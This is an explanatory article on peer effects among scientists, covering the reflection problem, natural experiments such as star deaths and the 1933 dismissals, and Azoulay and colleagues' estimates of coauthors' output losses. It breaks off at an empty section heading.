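# Peer effects and star scientists: what natural experiments in the history of science show

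## What peer effects among scientists are and how they might work

A peer effect in science is a change in one researcher's output caused by the presence, quality or behaviour of other researchers. Economists and sociologists study these effects because universities, funders and laboratories must decide whom to hire and where to place them. Much of that decision depends on whether a strong senior researcher who joins a group improves anyone else's work, and by how much.

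In *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) followed 140 departments of evolutionary biology from 1980 to 2008 and estimated that output per scientist rose by 46% after a department hired a star. On average, the scientists who were already there produced no more than before. Most of the rise came from people the department recruited after the star arrived.

### The main terms

A star scientist is a researcher in the extreme upper tail of output or recognition. Each study sets its own cutoff, so a result for one study's stars may not hold for another's. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, lists several cutoffs, including those from a well-known study of biotechnology and a study of the pharmaceutical industry. The first used the top 0.75% of contributors to GenBank, a database of genetic sequences, and the second required publication and citation counts three standard deviations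 above the mean. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, defined stars more broadly, including 10,349 life scientists, about 5% of the relevant labour market, who met at least one of seven criteria such as heavy funding, heavy citation or an early-career prize.

A spillover is a benefit or cost that one researcher's work brings to others who did not pay for it. If junior scientists accept lower wages to work with a star, they have paid for part of the star's help, and that part is not a spillover. Oettl had no data on such payments, so he declined to call the effects he measured spillovers.

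Co-location means working in the same department, building or office, depending on the study. Azoulay and colleagues defined it as employment at the same institution, so two co-located people at a large medical school may work several buildings apart. Intellectual proximity is how closely two researchers' topics overlap. Azoulay and colleagues measured it with the subject keywords attached to every article in PubMed, the American index of biomedical papers. They counted the keywords that a star and a coauthor shared in papers written separately, then divided by the number of keywords the coauthor had used. A coauthor with 40 keywords, 10 of them also used by the star, scores 0.25, close to the sample average.

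### Why the research concentrates on stars

Scientific output is very unequal. Lotka observed in 1926 that the top 6% of physicists produced more than half of all papers. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, cite their earlier finding that in Poland the top 1% of scientists produced about 10% of national output and the top 10% about half, with little change over three decades. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026), researchers' publication counts best fit a lognormal distribution, which has many modest values and a long tail of very high ones. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, found that the most-cited 1% of scientists increased their share of citations from 14% in 2000 to 21% in 2015.

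Papers and citations partly reflect money and reputation, so Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to measure productivity without them. They surveyed American professors about how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, and inferred from the answers how productive each professor expected to be. Within major fields, the estimated productivity of the researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times that of the researcher at the 10th. The ratio fell to about 29 in narrower fields and with further controls. The paper treats these figures as plausible upper bounds and cannot separate a person's fixed ability from advantages built up over a career.

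High output is poor evidence of high influence on other scientists. Oettl classified immunologists by how much they published and how often other authors thanked them in acknowledgements. He calls a productive scientist of only average helpfulness a "lone wolf" and a helpful one of average output a "maven". The usual definition of a star is based on output, so it includes lone wolves but not mavens. Researchers focus on stars partly because a few scientists produce so much of the work that they seem likely to have the most to give others, and partly because, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, the careers of eminent scientists are easier to trace.

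### Eight channels

The channel that gets the most attention is the sharing of ideas and know-how. Much scientific knowledge stays tacit for years, meaning that the people who have it have not written it down in a form others can use. Balzer and Benlahlou (2026), in *Strategic Interactions in Science and Technology Networks*, give the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. It spread slowly at first because newcomers had to learn it directly from experienced practitioners. Such know-how should help people in close contact with the star, whereas an idea shared in print or by letter could help anyone working on the same topic.

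A star may also supply a skill that a team lacks. Suppose a cell biology group depends on one senior coauthor to design its imaging experiments. If she leaves, the papers in progress stall until the group finds another specialist. The drop in output should affect current joint projects and then fade. Azoulay and colleagues use this as a test, because a missing skill alone can't easily explain a permanent drop that extends to papers written without the star.

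Training works more slowly. A doctoral student learns from a supervisor which problems are worth working on and what counts as a finished result, and carries this to later jobs. *Which Peers Matter*, by Borjas and Doran, summarises research by the economist Fabian Waldinger, who found that when leading German scientists emigrated under the Nazis, the doctoral students they left behind suffered.

Unlike training, feedback is something established researchers need too. In Oettl's study of immunologists, when a highly helpful scientist died, the quality of their coauthors' later work fell, but the quantity did not. Critique and advice mattered more than gifts of material or technical work. That is plausible, because coauthors can keep using a cell line after its donor dies but can no longer get the donor's comments on new drafts.

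Peers can motivate one another without sharing knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of grocery cashiers by the economists Mas and Moretti, in which the arrival of a highly productive worker raised the output only of coworkers who saw the newcomer in their daily work. Scientists do very different work, and their effort is harder for colleagues to observe. If the same pressure operates in a laboratory, it should affect office neighbours whatever their research topics.

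Gatekeeping is a star's control over grants, journals, jobs or introductions, as distinct from the star's ideas. A star can have such control through a seat on a review panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. A well-known name can also help by itself. Agrawal and colleagues describe a natural experiment at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards, whose announcements of new submissions sometimes hid a well-known author behind "et al." Submissions were more likely to be published when the name was visible. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the distinction between gatekeeping and ideas matters for policy, because the death of a star who was only a gatekeeper moves resources from one group of scientists to another, while the loss of a source of ideas may harm science as a whole.

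Stars attract other good people. In the evolutionary biology departments, the mean quality of new recruits rose by more than 64% after a star arrived. Science as a whole may gain nothing from this, because the recruits would otherwise have worked somewhere else. A star's name can also reassure outsiders who have little else to judge by. Firms about to go public benefit from a link with a Nobel laureate, and benefit more when the other signs of their quality are weak.

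Finally, stars compete with their peers for jobs, grants and journal space. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States, and Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans whose research overlapped with theirs became less productive. In *Which Peers Matter*, Borjas and Doran model both this competition and the benefit of new ideas. In the simplest version, a mathematician's productivity changes by (φ − *s*) × *m* while resources such as faculty posts and computers stay fixed, where *m* is the percentage growth in the number of mathematicians, φ is the percentage rise in total output from a 1% larger stock of ideas, and *s* is the share of output due to those resources. Once the resources have grown in proportion, the change is φ × *m*. The measured effect can therefore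 be negative or positive depending on when it is measured. With illustrative values of φ = 0.2, *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 10%, each mathematician first becomes 1% less productive and later 2% more productive than at the start.

The table sets out who should gain or lose under each channel when a star arrives.

| Channel | Coauthors | Office neighbours | Students | Same topic, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
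| Ideas and know-how | Gain | Gain if their topic is close | Gain | Gain if the ideas travel |
| Missing skill | Gain while projects run | No change | Gain if on the project | No change |
| Training | Little change | Little change | Large, lasting gain | No change |
| Feedback | Gain, mostly in quality | Gain if they ask for it | Gain | Little change |
| Motivation | Gain only if nearby | Gain on any topic | Gain if nearby | No change |
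| Gatekeeping | Gain | Gain if the star favours them | Gain | Lose if funds move away |
| Attracting recruits | No direct change | Gain later, from better colleagues | Gain later | Lose potential recruits |
| Competition | Gain or lose | Lose posts and money | Face fewer openings | Lose jobs and journal space |

Coauthors gain under several of these channels, so researchers cannot tell which one is responsible just from finding that coauthors do better with a star. They have to compare coauthors with each other, for example those who work on the star's topic with those who don't. Results for people on the same topic are harder to interpret, because ideas and competition have opposite effects on their output and researchers observe only the net effect.

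### Colleagues, coauthors and students

People often use "working with" a star to mean any of three relationships. A colleague shares a department or institution with the star, a coauthor has published with the star, and a student has trained under the star. One person can be all three, but that is uncommon among established scientists. Azoulay and colleagues traced the faculty coauthors of stars who later died. Only about 12% of these coauthors worked at the star's institution when the star died, and about 8% were former trainees. The average pair had written fewer than three papers together.

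Whether a study finds peer effects can depend on which relationship between scientists it examines. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger (2009) studied German scientists who lost peers in the dismissals of 1933 and found losses among coauthors of the dismissed but none among their department colleagues. Borjas and Doran distinguish closeness in ideas, in geography and in collaboration. They argue that natural experiments have differed in which kind of close peer they removed or added, and suggest that this explains much of the disagreement in the literature.

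Even "colleague" can be too broad a category, because an average over a whole university can hide an effect among the few people who work on related topics. French universities used to receive some of their economics professors through a national contest, so Bosquet and colleagues could study arrivals that the departments had not fully chosen. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (2026) reports that they found no peer effect when they treated the whole university as the peer group. When they counted only colleagues in the same field of economics, each extra publication by those colleagues raised a researcher's output by about 0.6 publications.

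### Measuring output

Most of these studies count papers, and a raw count gives the same weight to a minor note and a major discovery. Quality-adjusted publication counts weight each paper by journal impact or citations. Azoulay and colleagues use the journal's impact factor, which is the average number of citations its articles receive in a given year. One paper in a journal with an impact factor of 10 counts as much as five papers in journals with a factor of 2.

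They admit that the adjustment is flawed because it gives every article in a journal the same weight, whether or not anyone cites it. Counting citations to the article itself solves that problem, but citations also depend on the prestige of the journal and the reputation of the author, as Kwiek and Roszka note. This is a particular problem for research on stars. Betancourt, Jochem and Otner argue in *Standing on the shoulders of giants* that a star's status reduces other scientists' doubts about a coauthor's quality and so wins the coauthor's ideas more recognition. A junior researcher's citations could then rise after a collaboration with a star even if the work was no better.

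Joint papers also make peer effects harder to measure, because a coauthor's paper count rises by one even if the star does most of the work. Oettl therefore also examines what coauthors publish without the star, as do Azoulay and colleagues.

### Three research tools

Comparing scientists who have strong colleagues with scientists who do not is a poor way to find peer effects. Able researchers tend to choose, or be chosen by, able colleagues (sorting), and it is hard to tell whether a group shapes its members or only reflects what they are already like (the reflection problem). Waldinger adds that shared luck, such as a new laboratory, can raise everyone's output at once, which an outsider may mistake for influence.

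A natural experiment is an outside event that changes who some researchers work with, for reasons unrelated to those researchers' prospects. Examples include the sudden death of a star and the dismissal of Jewish scientists in 1933. The scientists who remained had not chosen the event, and some departments lost many people while others lost nobody. But the event may also affect the remaining scientists in other ways. A government that expels professors may also cut budgets or frighten those who stay, so anyone studying the event has to show that such side effects do not explain the result.

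Researchers usually analyze such an event with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among those affected with the change among those not affected. If one of two groups of scientists loses a star, for example, the method compares how much each group changes from before the loss to after it.

| Papers per scientist per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that lost a star | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
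| Comparison group | 1.8 | 2.3 | +0.5 |

The first group's output rose by 0.2 papers per scientist per year after its loss, but output was rising everywhere, and without the loss the group would presumably have gained 0.5 papers too and reached 2.5. The estimated effect is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 papers per scientist per year, or 12% below the expected level. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that they would have followed the same trend, which nobody can observe directly. Azoulay and colleagues try to make this assumption credible by pairing each bereaved coauthor with a scientist of similar career age and past output whose star coauthor was still alive.

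An instrumental variable is an outside source of variation used to isolate the part of a cause that is unrelated to confounding factors. Borjas and Doran used one to study how mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union were affected when their peers left. A simple comparison could mislead, since people may have fled the weakest institutes, where output was going to fall anyway. But Jewish mathematicians had a stronger motive to leave because of a long history of anti-Semitism, and nobody choosing colleagues in the 1980s could have foreseen the Soviet collapse. Borjas and Doran therefore used the share of a mathematician's peers who were Jewish to predict how many peers would emigrate, then related the mathematician's output to the predicted departures. The method works only if that share predicts emigration and affects later output only through emigration. The data can confirm the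 first condition, but the second has to be argued from history.

Balzer and Benlahlou, who study cancer researchers, predict who will collaborate with whom from traits such as a shared institution and similar demographics, and use the predicted ties as an instrument for the real ones. But researchers also sort into institutions, so the estimates depend heavily on the statistical controls for research communities. The Soviet instrument is easier to defend because it relies on an upheaval that the mathematicians neither chose nor expected.

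## Why correlation between colleagues' output does not show influence

Members of the same group tend to behave alike. Most people in a strong department publish a lot, but this does not show that they make one another productive. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the difficulty to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. However long they watched, someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

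### The reflection problem in equations

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, gave the difficulty its name, the reflection problem, and distinguished two ways in which a group might influence a member. An endogenous effect comes from what the peers do. A researcher publishes more, for example, because colleagues are publishing more. An exogenous or contextual effect comes from what the peers are like, such as how well trained they are, whatever they happen to publish. The usual equation containing both, which economists call the linear-in-means model, is

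y_i = α + β·ȳ + γ·x̄ + δ·x_i + e_i

y_i is the output of researcher *i*, say in papers per year, and x_i is something fixed beforehand, say years of training. The averages of output and training in the researcher's group are ȳ and x̄. The endogenous effect is β, the contextual effect is γ, and the effect of the researcher's own training is δ. The baseline is α, and e_i covers everything else. We assume for now that e_i is unrelated to the group, so that there is no sorting and no shared luck.

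The trouble is that ȳ consists of the very outputs the equation should explain. To see the consequence, average both sides over a large group. The e_i terms average out to zero, x_i becomes x̄, and

ȳ = α + β·ȳ + (γ + δ)·x̄

Moving the ȳ terms to one side gives, for β below 1,

ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)·x̄] / (1 − β)

Average output therefore depends only on average training. Now put this expression into the first equation in place of ȳ. The total coefficient on x̄ becomes β(γ + δ)/(1 − β) + γ, which simplifies to (γ + βδ)/(1 − β), and the equation becomes

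y_i = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βδ)/(1 − β)]·x̄ + δ·x_i + e_i

From data on output and training, we can estimate three numbers in this last equation: the constant, the coefficient on x̄, and δ. But these depend on four unknowns (α, β, γ and δ), so different combinations of β and γ fit the data equally well.

| | Colleagues' output matters | Colleagues' training matters |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.5 | 0 |
| γ | 0 | 1 |
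| δ | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient on x̄ | (0 + 0.5 × 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 1 | (1 + 0 × 1)/(1 − 0) = 1 |
| Social multiplier, 1/(1 − β) | 2 | 1 |

The constant does not distinguish the two cases either, because it is 2 in both if α = 1 in the first and α = 2 in the second.

The two cases have different implications for policy. Suppose a funder gives technicians to five members of a group of ten, and each technician directly raises a researcher's output by 2 papers a year without changing anyone's training. If only colleagues' training matters, those five gain 2 papers each, the other five gain nothing, and the group average rises by 1. If colleagues' output matters, and each member writes 0.5 more papers for every 1-paper rise in the group average, the extra papers lead to further papers and the average rises by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The five with technicians gain 3 papers each and the others gain 1. A funder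 who confused the two cases could misjudge the return on the money by a factor of two.

The distinction matters less for hiring, because a department that wants to know how better-trained recruits would affect its present members needs only the coefficient on x̄, which is the same in both cases. But this holds only if e_i is unrelated to the group, which is hard to believe among scientists.

### A laboratory that picks winners

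Suppose four junior researchers differ in ability and nobody influences anybody. Ana will write 4 papers a year wherever she works, Ben 3, Chloe 2 and Dev 1. A star's laboratory takes the best two, Ana and Ben, while Chloe and Dev go to an ordinary laboratory.

| Junior | Own papers per year | Laboratory | Labmate's papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | Star's | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | Star's | 4 |
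| Chloe | 2 | Ordinary | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | Ordinary | 2 |

Juniors in the star's laboratory average 3.5 papers a year and the others average 1.5, so the star appears to add 2 papers a year. The true effect is zero, so Dev would still write one paper a year if he moved there. The juniors also seem to influence one another, because a regression line through these four cases shows 0.6 more papers for each extra paper by the labmate.

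An analyst could compare only juniors with similar records, but that works only if the records show everything the star based the choice on. If Ben and Chloe both finished their doctorates with two papers, and the star chose Ben because he had better ideas at interview, the analyst would treat the two as equally able. When Ben's better ideas lead him to write one more paper a year than Chloe, the analyst would wrongly attribute the difference to the star's influence.

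Selection is even stronger among coauthors than among laboratory members, because both sides have to agree to work together. Balzer and Benlahlou point out that able authors may choose promising projects and meet other able authors through them. In that case the quality of the project explains both the collaboration and the success.

A lottery for the two places would solve the problem with the star. The difference between the two laboratories, averaged over the six possible pairs of winners, is zero. A single draw could still produce a difference of up to 2 papers in either direction, so the analyst would need many such laboratories.

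### Shared causes and wrongly drawn groups

Shared luck is harder to remove than fixed differences in ability. Comparing researchers with their own past removes the fixed differences, but not the effect of a new laboratory that opened partway through. Similarly, a department may hire a star in a topic because the topic is taking off, in which case its existing specialists in that topic would have gained papers and citations anyway. In a before-and-after comparison, those gains would look like the star's effect.

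Random assignment does not remove shared causes. Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, re-examined data from Dartmouth College, which matches first-year roommates at random after taking a few preferences into account. Among 1,589 roommates, a student whose roommate's grade average was one point higher had an average about 0.11 points higher. Students' own scores on the SAT, an admissions test taken before the roommates met, predicted their grades well, but their roommates' scores made no difference. Angrist concludes that roommates' grades moved together because of things that affected them both. A hard-working roommate might still help in ways that test scores miss, but a college could not use that to plan its rooms, because it has to assign them using information like test scores.

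Angrist describes a similar case from medicine. A well-known study found that obesity was correlated among friends and suggested that it spreads through social networks. Other researchers then found strong correlations among friends in acne, headaches and height, even though friends cannot affect each other's height.

All of this assumes that the analyst knows who the peers are. Manski proved that an analyst who does not already know this cannot infer it from data on behaviour. In his example, two analysts study the same records of students' achievement, ability and ethnicity. One assumes that students' peers are those of the same ability and ethnicity, and finds the data consistent with pure imitation, in which ability has no direct effect. The other assumes that peers are all students of the same ethnicity and that ability and ethnicity can affect achievement directly, and finds the data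 consistent with no peer effect.

The department is the convenient peer group to use when studying scientists, because staff lists exist. But if only two of a researcher's twenty colleagues work on anything related, the departmental average changes mostly because of the other eighteen, which can hide a real effect from those two.

### Peer effects produced by arithmetic

Angrist's larger complaint is that some common methods would find a peer effect even if people had no influence on each other. The crudest method relates each person's output to the average of a group that includes that person. The slope is then always exactly 1, even for random numbers sorted into groups. Among the four juniors, the laboratory averages differ by 2 papers, and the average output of the people in them also differs by 2 papers because it is the same quantity.

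Leaving each person out of their own group's average does not solve the problem. In groups of two, the slope then equals the share of the variation in output that comes from differences between groups. That is the 0.6 found for the four juniors, and it reflects selection alone. Anything that makes groups differ, whether selection, equipment or the weather, will produce a positive slope.

If a lottery forms the groups, the correlation can be biased in the opposite direction. Nobody can be their own peer, so Ana, who writes 4 papers, draws her labmate from juniors who write 3, 2 and 1, an average of 2, while Dev, who writes 1, draws his from those who write 4, 3 and 2, an average of 3. The ablest people get slightly weaker peers on average, which can hide a real benefit unless the analyst adjusts for each person's own ability. Angrist shows this with data from an experiment in Kenya that randomly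 split the first-graders in each of 61 schools into two classes. A one-point rise in classmates' earlier scores went with a gain of 0.36 points after adjusting for the pupil's own earlier score, but only 0.09 points without that adjustment.

More elaborate models add personal characteristics to estimate the social multiplier. Angrist shows that the estimate is then roughly the ratio of the slope across group averages to the slope across individuals, so anything that makes the two slopes differ will look like social influence. One study tested whether students who drank beer in high school were more likely to join a fraternity or sorority at Dartmouth. The slope was about 0.10 across both individuals and rooms, but 0.15 across dormitory floors and 0.23 across whole buildings, which implied multipliers of about 1, 1.4 and 2.2. The study concluded that social forces are stronger in larger groups.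 Angrist noticed that the margin of error had grown fivefold between rooms and buildings, and he attributes the pattern to how these estimates behave when there are few groups and they hardly differ.

Errors in the data can also create an apparent peer effect. Using American census records, Angrist found that men in states with one more year of average schooling earned about 3% more, after adjusting for their own schooling. When he added random errors to the individual schooling figures, the apparent benefit of living among educated people rose to almost 5%. The errors blurred each man's own schooling but largely cancelled out in the state averages, so the averages picked up part of the effect of his own schooling. This is a serious problem for studies of scientists, because a short list of past papers is a poor measure of ability. A selective department's average may be a better measure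 of a new member's ability than that member's own record.

Administrators have acted on such estimates at least once. Three economists found that weak first-year students at the United States Air Force Academy seemed to benefit from classmates with high verbal scores, and they used the finding to design new squadrons. When they randomly assigned cadets to designed or ordinary squadrons, the new design had no overall benefit, and the weak students it was meant to help did slightly worse, if anything. The economists attributed this to students forming cliques within the squadrons, while Angrist thinks the original estimate was spurious. Under either explanation, the estimate failed to predict the effect of rearranging the groups.

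### What networks can add

Scientists do not work in closed groups where everyone is everyone else's peer, and this can help researchers identify peer influence. Cohen-Cole (2004) argued that the reflection problem is specific to cases where people respond to a single reference group. In 2009, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin set out a method for identifying peer effects in networks that uses the characteristics of a person's indirect contacts.

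Suppose Ines has written papers only with Jonas, and Jonas has also written with Karl, but Ines and Karl have no contact. Karl's training may affect Jonas's output, but it can affect Ines only through Jonas, so it can serve as an instrumental variable for Jonas's output. If an extra year of training for Karl raises Jonas's output by 0.4 papers and Ines's by 0.2, then β, the effect of Jonas's output on Ines's, is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. In a closed group, Karl would also be Ines's peer. His training could then affect her output directly, an effect measured by γ, and the ratio would no longer give β.

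The method assumes that the recorded network is accurate. If Ines and Karl talk at conferences every year without writing a paper together, Karl's training can also affect Ines directly. The method also assumes that people did not form ties for reasons related to their output. As Balzer and Benlahlou note, curious people may seek one another out, and curiosity may also make them productive. Karl's training would then partly indicate how curious Ines is.

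In their own study of cancer researchers, they try to get around this second problem by building instruments from predicted ties instead of actual ones. They linked 947 inventors through earlier patents and between 991 and 1,236 authors through joint papers from 2010 and 2011, with the number of authors depending on how finely they divided the network into research communities. The odds that two authors collaborated were roughly six to seven times as high if they were at the same institution, and about two and a half times as high if they shared a past coauthor.

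They found that doubling one coauthor's citation-weighted output would raise a researcher's own by roughly 0.5% to 0.8%, before any feedback between the two. This effect is small for one coauthor but adds up across many. The effect was larger among inventors. Researchers who produced more science also produced more valuable patents at the same time, but more patenting had no detectable effect on their science.

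A statistical check suggested that the usual network instruments were invalid for the coauthors, but it no longer did so once the predicted ties replaced the real ones. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the check tests only whether the instruments agree with one another, and instruments that share a flaw can agree. For example, researchers at the same cancer centre are more likely to collaborate but also share its equipment, and adjusting for research communities removes only what a whole community has in common. A joint paper also appears to count towards each author's output, which would link coauthors' output even if neither had influenced the other. With the finest division into communities, the coauthor effect was only weakly significant.

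Angrist doubts that network models of this kind escape his criticism, because an equation can yield a definite value for β that has no social meaning. Manski is nearly as skeptical of instrumental variables in general. He recalls that economists welcomed them as a solution in the 1970s, then found that they had replaced one doubtful assumption with others just as doubtful.

### What natural experiments leave unsolved

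Angrist recommends designs that separate the people who might be influenced from those who might influence them, and that change the second group for reasons unrelated to the first. The sudden death of a star comes close to this. The researcher follows only the surviving scientists, and the dead star's output can no longer respond to theirs. The researcher can measure the total effect of the loss but cannot separate β from γ, because the survivors lose the star's output and knowledge together.

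That total may include more than peer effects. Suppose six professors share 24 courses a year and a government dismisses two. If nobody replaces them, the other four each teach six courses instead of four and may publish less for that reason alone. The star's grants may end, leaving technicians unpaid and equipment idle. Grief or fear may slow people down. Comparing colleagues within the department can help, since extra teaching should reduce everyone's output, while the loss of ideas should mostly affect those working on related topics. This helps less with funding, because people who shared the star's topic probably also shared the star's grants.

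Another problem is that the event may also change the comparison group's output. Suppose bereaved coauthors lose 0.2 papers a year, while the comparison scientists gain 0.1 because they win grants the star would have won. Difference-in-differences would give −0.3, a third of which is the comparison scientists' gain. But if the comparison scientists had relied on the star's ideas and also lost 0.1, the estimate would be −0.1, half the true loss.

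*A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* cites a count in which about 40% of the experimental papers in the five leading economics journals in 2020 discussed spillovers as a possible threat to their results. Experimenters can address spillovers by treating a different share of people in each group and seeing how the untreated members fare. Researchers studying past deaths or dismissals cannot do that. They can choose comparison scientists who were further from the star, but these are also likely to differ more from the scientists who lost the star.

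Finally, losing a star may not be the reverse of gaining one. A death breaks up collaborations that took years to build, so the immediate loss may be larger than anything a new star could add in the first few years. But coauthors keep the techniques they have already learned, so they may lose less than the star gave them over a career. Hiring a star also takes salary and laboratory space that the department could have used for other people, and the department does not always get these back when a star dies.

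## What happens to coauthors when a star scientist dies

When a star in American biomedical research dies suddenly, the star's faculty coauthors produce about 8% less than they otherwise would have. Azoulay and colleagues estimated this from 112 such deaths between 1979 and 2003. Because the deaths were sudden, sorting is much less of a problem here than in ordinary comparisons between colleagues.

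### The stars and their coauthors

The researchers started from their list of 10,349 elite life scientists and found 248 who had died at 67 or younger while still publishing or holding grants. Most obituaries mention the cause of death, which let the researchers remove 136 of them whose colleagues might have seen the death coming, usually because of cancer. Many of the remaining 112 died of heart attacks, others in car crashes or scuba-diving accidents, and one after a stone hit his head. The 112 were 57 on average when they died and had published about 140 papers each.

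The researchers used a computer program to find the coauthors by comparing the author names on each star's papers with a yearly census of American medical school faculty. PubMed gave only surnames and initials, so many names matched more than one person, and the researchers dropped those names. For Jeffrey Isner, a gene therapy pioneer who died in 2001, the program found 355 possible coauthors and the researchers kept 177. Across all the stars they kept 5,267, an average of 47 per star.

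Most of these coauthors were no longer working with the star. On average, their last joint paper had appeared nine years before the death, and more than half had led a project under an R01, the NIH's standard grant for independent research. The census covers only faculty, so graduate students and postdoctoral fellows are missing unless they later got a medical school post, and any who left science after losing a supervisor are not counted. The researchers also left out former trainees who were less than five years past their degree when the star died. The 8% figure therefore applies to established scientists, most of whom worked in other laboratories.

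The comparison scientists were coauthors of elite scientists who had not died early. The researchers matched them to the bereaved coauthors on career age, past output, the number of papers written with the star, the time since the last of those papers, and the star's citation count. Collaborations often become more productive for some years and then fade, and without the last three criteria this ordinary fading could look like an effect of the death. The researchers found a match for 5,064 coauthors (96%), and the two groups' output followed the same trend until the deaths.

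### From a coefficient to a percentage

The main equation is

E[y_jt] = exp(β₀ + β₁·AfterDeath_it + f(age_jt) + δ_t + γ_ij)

y_jt is the output of coauthor *j* in year *t*, measured in papers weighted by journal impact factor. AfterDeath_it is 0 until star *i* dies and 1 from the following year on, and for the comparison scientists it is always 0. The term f(age_jt) allows output to rise and fall over a career, and δ_t covers whatever affects everyone in a given year. γ_ij is a separate constant for each pair of coauthor and star, which removes lasting differences such as ability. β₁ is then the difference-in-differences estimate.

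This is a Poisson regression, which suits outcomes that are never negative and often zero. The coauthors published nothing in about a quarter of the years. Because the terms are inside an exponential, each one multiplies output instead of adding to it. The estimate of β₁ is −0.086, and exp(−0.086) = 0.918, so output after the death is 8.2% lower than it would have been. The average coauthor produced about 19 impact-weighted points a year around the time of the death, so the loss is equivalent to one paper a year in a journal with an impact factor of about 1.6. The standard error is 0.025, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 13% for the fall in output.

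When the researchers counted only papers written without the star, the estimated fall in coauthors' output was smaller, at 5.3% (a coefficient of −0.054). This is closer to measuring the star's influence but may understate it, because coauthors can spend the time they would have spent on papers with the star on other papers, which raises this count.

The decline extended to highly cited papers. The researchers had citation counts for individual articles by the 1,416 bereaved coauthors who were themselves on the elite list. These coauthors' output of papers in the most-cited 1% fell by 15%, compared with 6 to 9% for broader groups of papers.

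### A slow decline without recovery

The gap between the bereaved and the comparison scientists widened year by year and became statistically significant only three or four years after the death. It showed no sign of closing over the 15 years plotted. Grief would more likely cause a sharp drop followed by a recovery. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take some years to use up the star's last ideas. They add that NIH grants usually run for three to five years, so the death may not affect coauthors' funding until they next apply. The delay could therefore reflect the loss of either the star's ideas or the star's help with funding.

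As a check, the researchers assigned made-up death dates to the comparison scientists' stars and estimated the effect again. It was almost exactly zero. The exact size of the decline is less well established than its existence. Adjusting for the star's age reduced it to 6.4%, while excluding scientists with close links between the bereaved and comparison groups raised it to 9.2%. In a December 2007 draft covering 137 stars, Azoulay and colleagues had reported a decline of 8 to 18%.

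Colleagues could foresee the deaths of 136 of the stars. The output of these stars' coauthors fell by only 3.7%, and their output on papers without the star did not fall at all. Azoulay and colleagues think that the coauthors, and perhaps the stars too, adjusted in advance. But advance warning should help people replace a skill or a patron more easily than a source of ideas, so this result counts somewhat against the view that coauthors lose a source of ideas. However, a long illness may reduce a star's contribution before the death, and comparing output before and after the death would then miss part of the loss.

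### Skills, favours or ideas

Azoulay and colleagues checked whether the effect was larger for some coauthors and stars than for others, to find out what the coauthors had lost. In the table, the baseline is the coefficient for coauthors outside the row's group, and the extra effect is the difference between that and the coefficient for coauthors in the group. An extra effect is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about twice its standard error.

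| Group | Baseline | Extra effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 papers with the star | −0.076 | −0.044 | 0.041 |
| 10 or more papers with the star | −0.076 | −0.026 | 0.068 |
| Joint paper in the last three years | −0.087 | −0.022 | 0.038 |
| Star recently on an NIH review panel | −0.105 | +0.042 | 0.064 |
| Former trainee of the star | −0.086 | +0.056 | 0.069 |
| Star in top quarter for NIH funding | −0.070 | −0.026 | 0.050 |
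| Top quarter for topic overlap | −0.067 | −0.115 | 0.059 |
| Star in top quarter for citations | −0.034 | −0.082 | 0.047 |

Losing a skill that their current projects needed may explain part of the coauthors' loss, but probably not most of it. If it were the main cause, close and recent collaborators should have lost the most. But their extra losses were small and could easily be due to chance, while people who had written only one or two papers with the star still lost 7.3%. The closest collaborators increased their work without the star by about 6%, presumably because they found new partners, although this estimate is also imprecise.

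The gatekeeping explanation implies that coauthors lose more when the star had more influence over funding. Yet they lost no more when the star had sat on an NIH review panel, had coauthors on such panels or was especially well funded. Former trainees, whom a star might be expected to favour, lost no more than other coauthors. Coauthors who held their own R01 grant should have depended less on the star's patronage, but their losses were no smaller.

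These tests are weaker than they look. Only about 5 of the 112 stars had served on a review panel in the five years before they died, and the estimate for their coauthors is too imprecise to rule out an extra loss of 8%. Azoulay and colleagues also could not test whether stars had influenced journal editors on their coauthors' behalf. The coauthors did win about 9% fewer NIH grants after the star died, though this estimate was only weakly significant. They may have won fewer because they had lost a patron or because they had fewer good ideas to propose.

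The evidence for ideas comes from the last two rows. Adding the baseline and extra effects gives −0.182, a fall of 16.6%, for coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with a fall of 6.5% for the others. The fall was 11% for coauthors of the most-cited stars and 3.3% for coauthors of less-cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star had held together an "invisible college", a scattered group of scientists working on a common topic, and that its members had lost a source of ideas they could not replace.

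Both results are statistically borderline, and Azoulay and colleagues describe their case as circumstantial. Topic overlap is also an imperfect test, because scientists who share a topic tend to submit to the same journals and review panels, where a star's support would help them most. The citation result is harder to explain by gatekeeping, because it stayed about the same when the researchers accounted for the star's funding.

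About 7.5% of the coauthors had appeared with the star only on papers where both were in the middle of the author list, which in the life sciences usually means a minor role. These coauthors, who may have barely known the star, appeared to lose nothing when the star died. If ideas spread mainly through print, they should have lost as much as anyone else on the same topic, so the result suggests that personal contact mattered too, though it is again only weakly significant.

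### Distance and career stage

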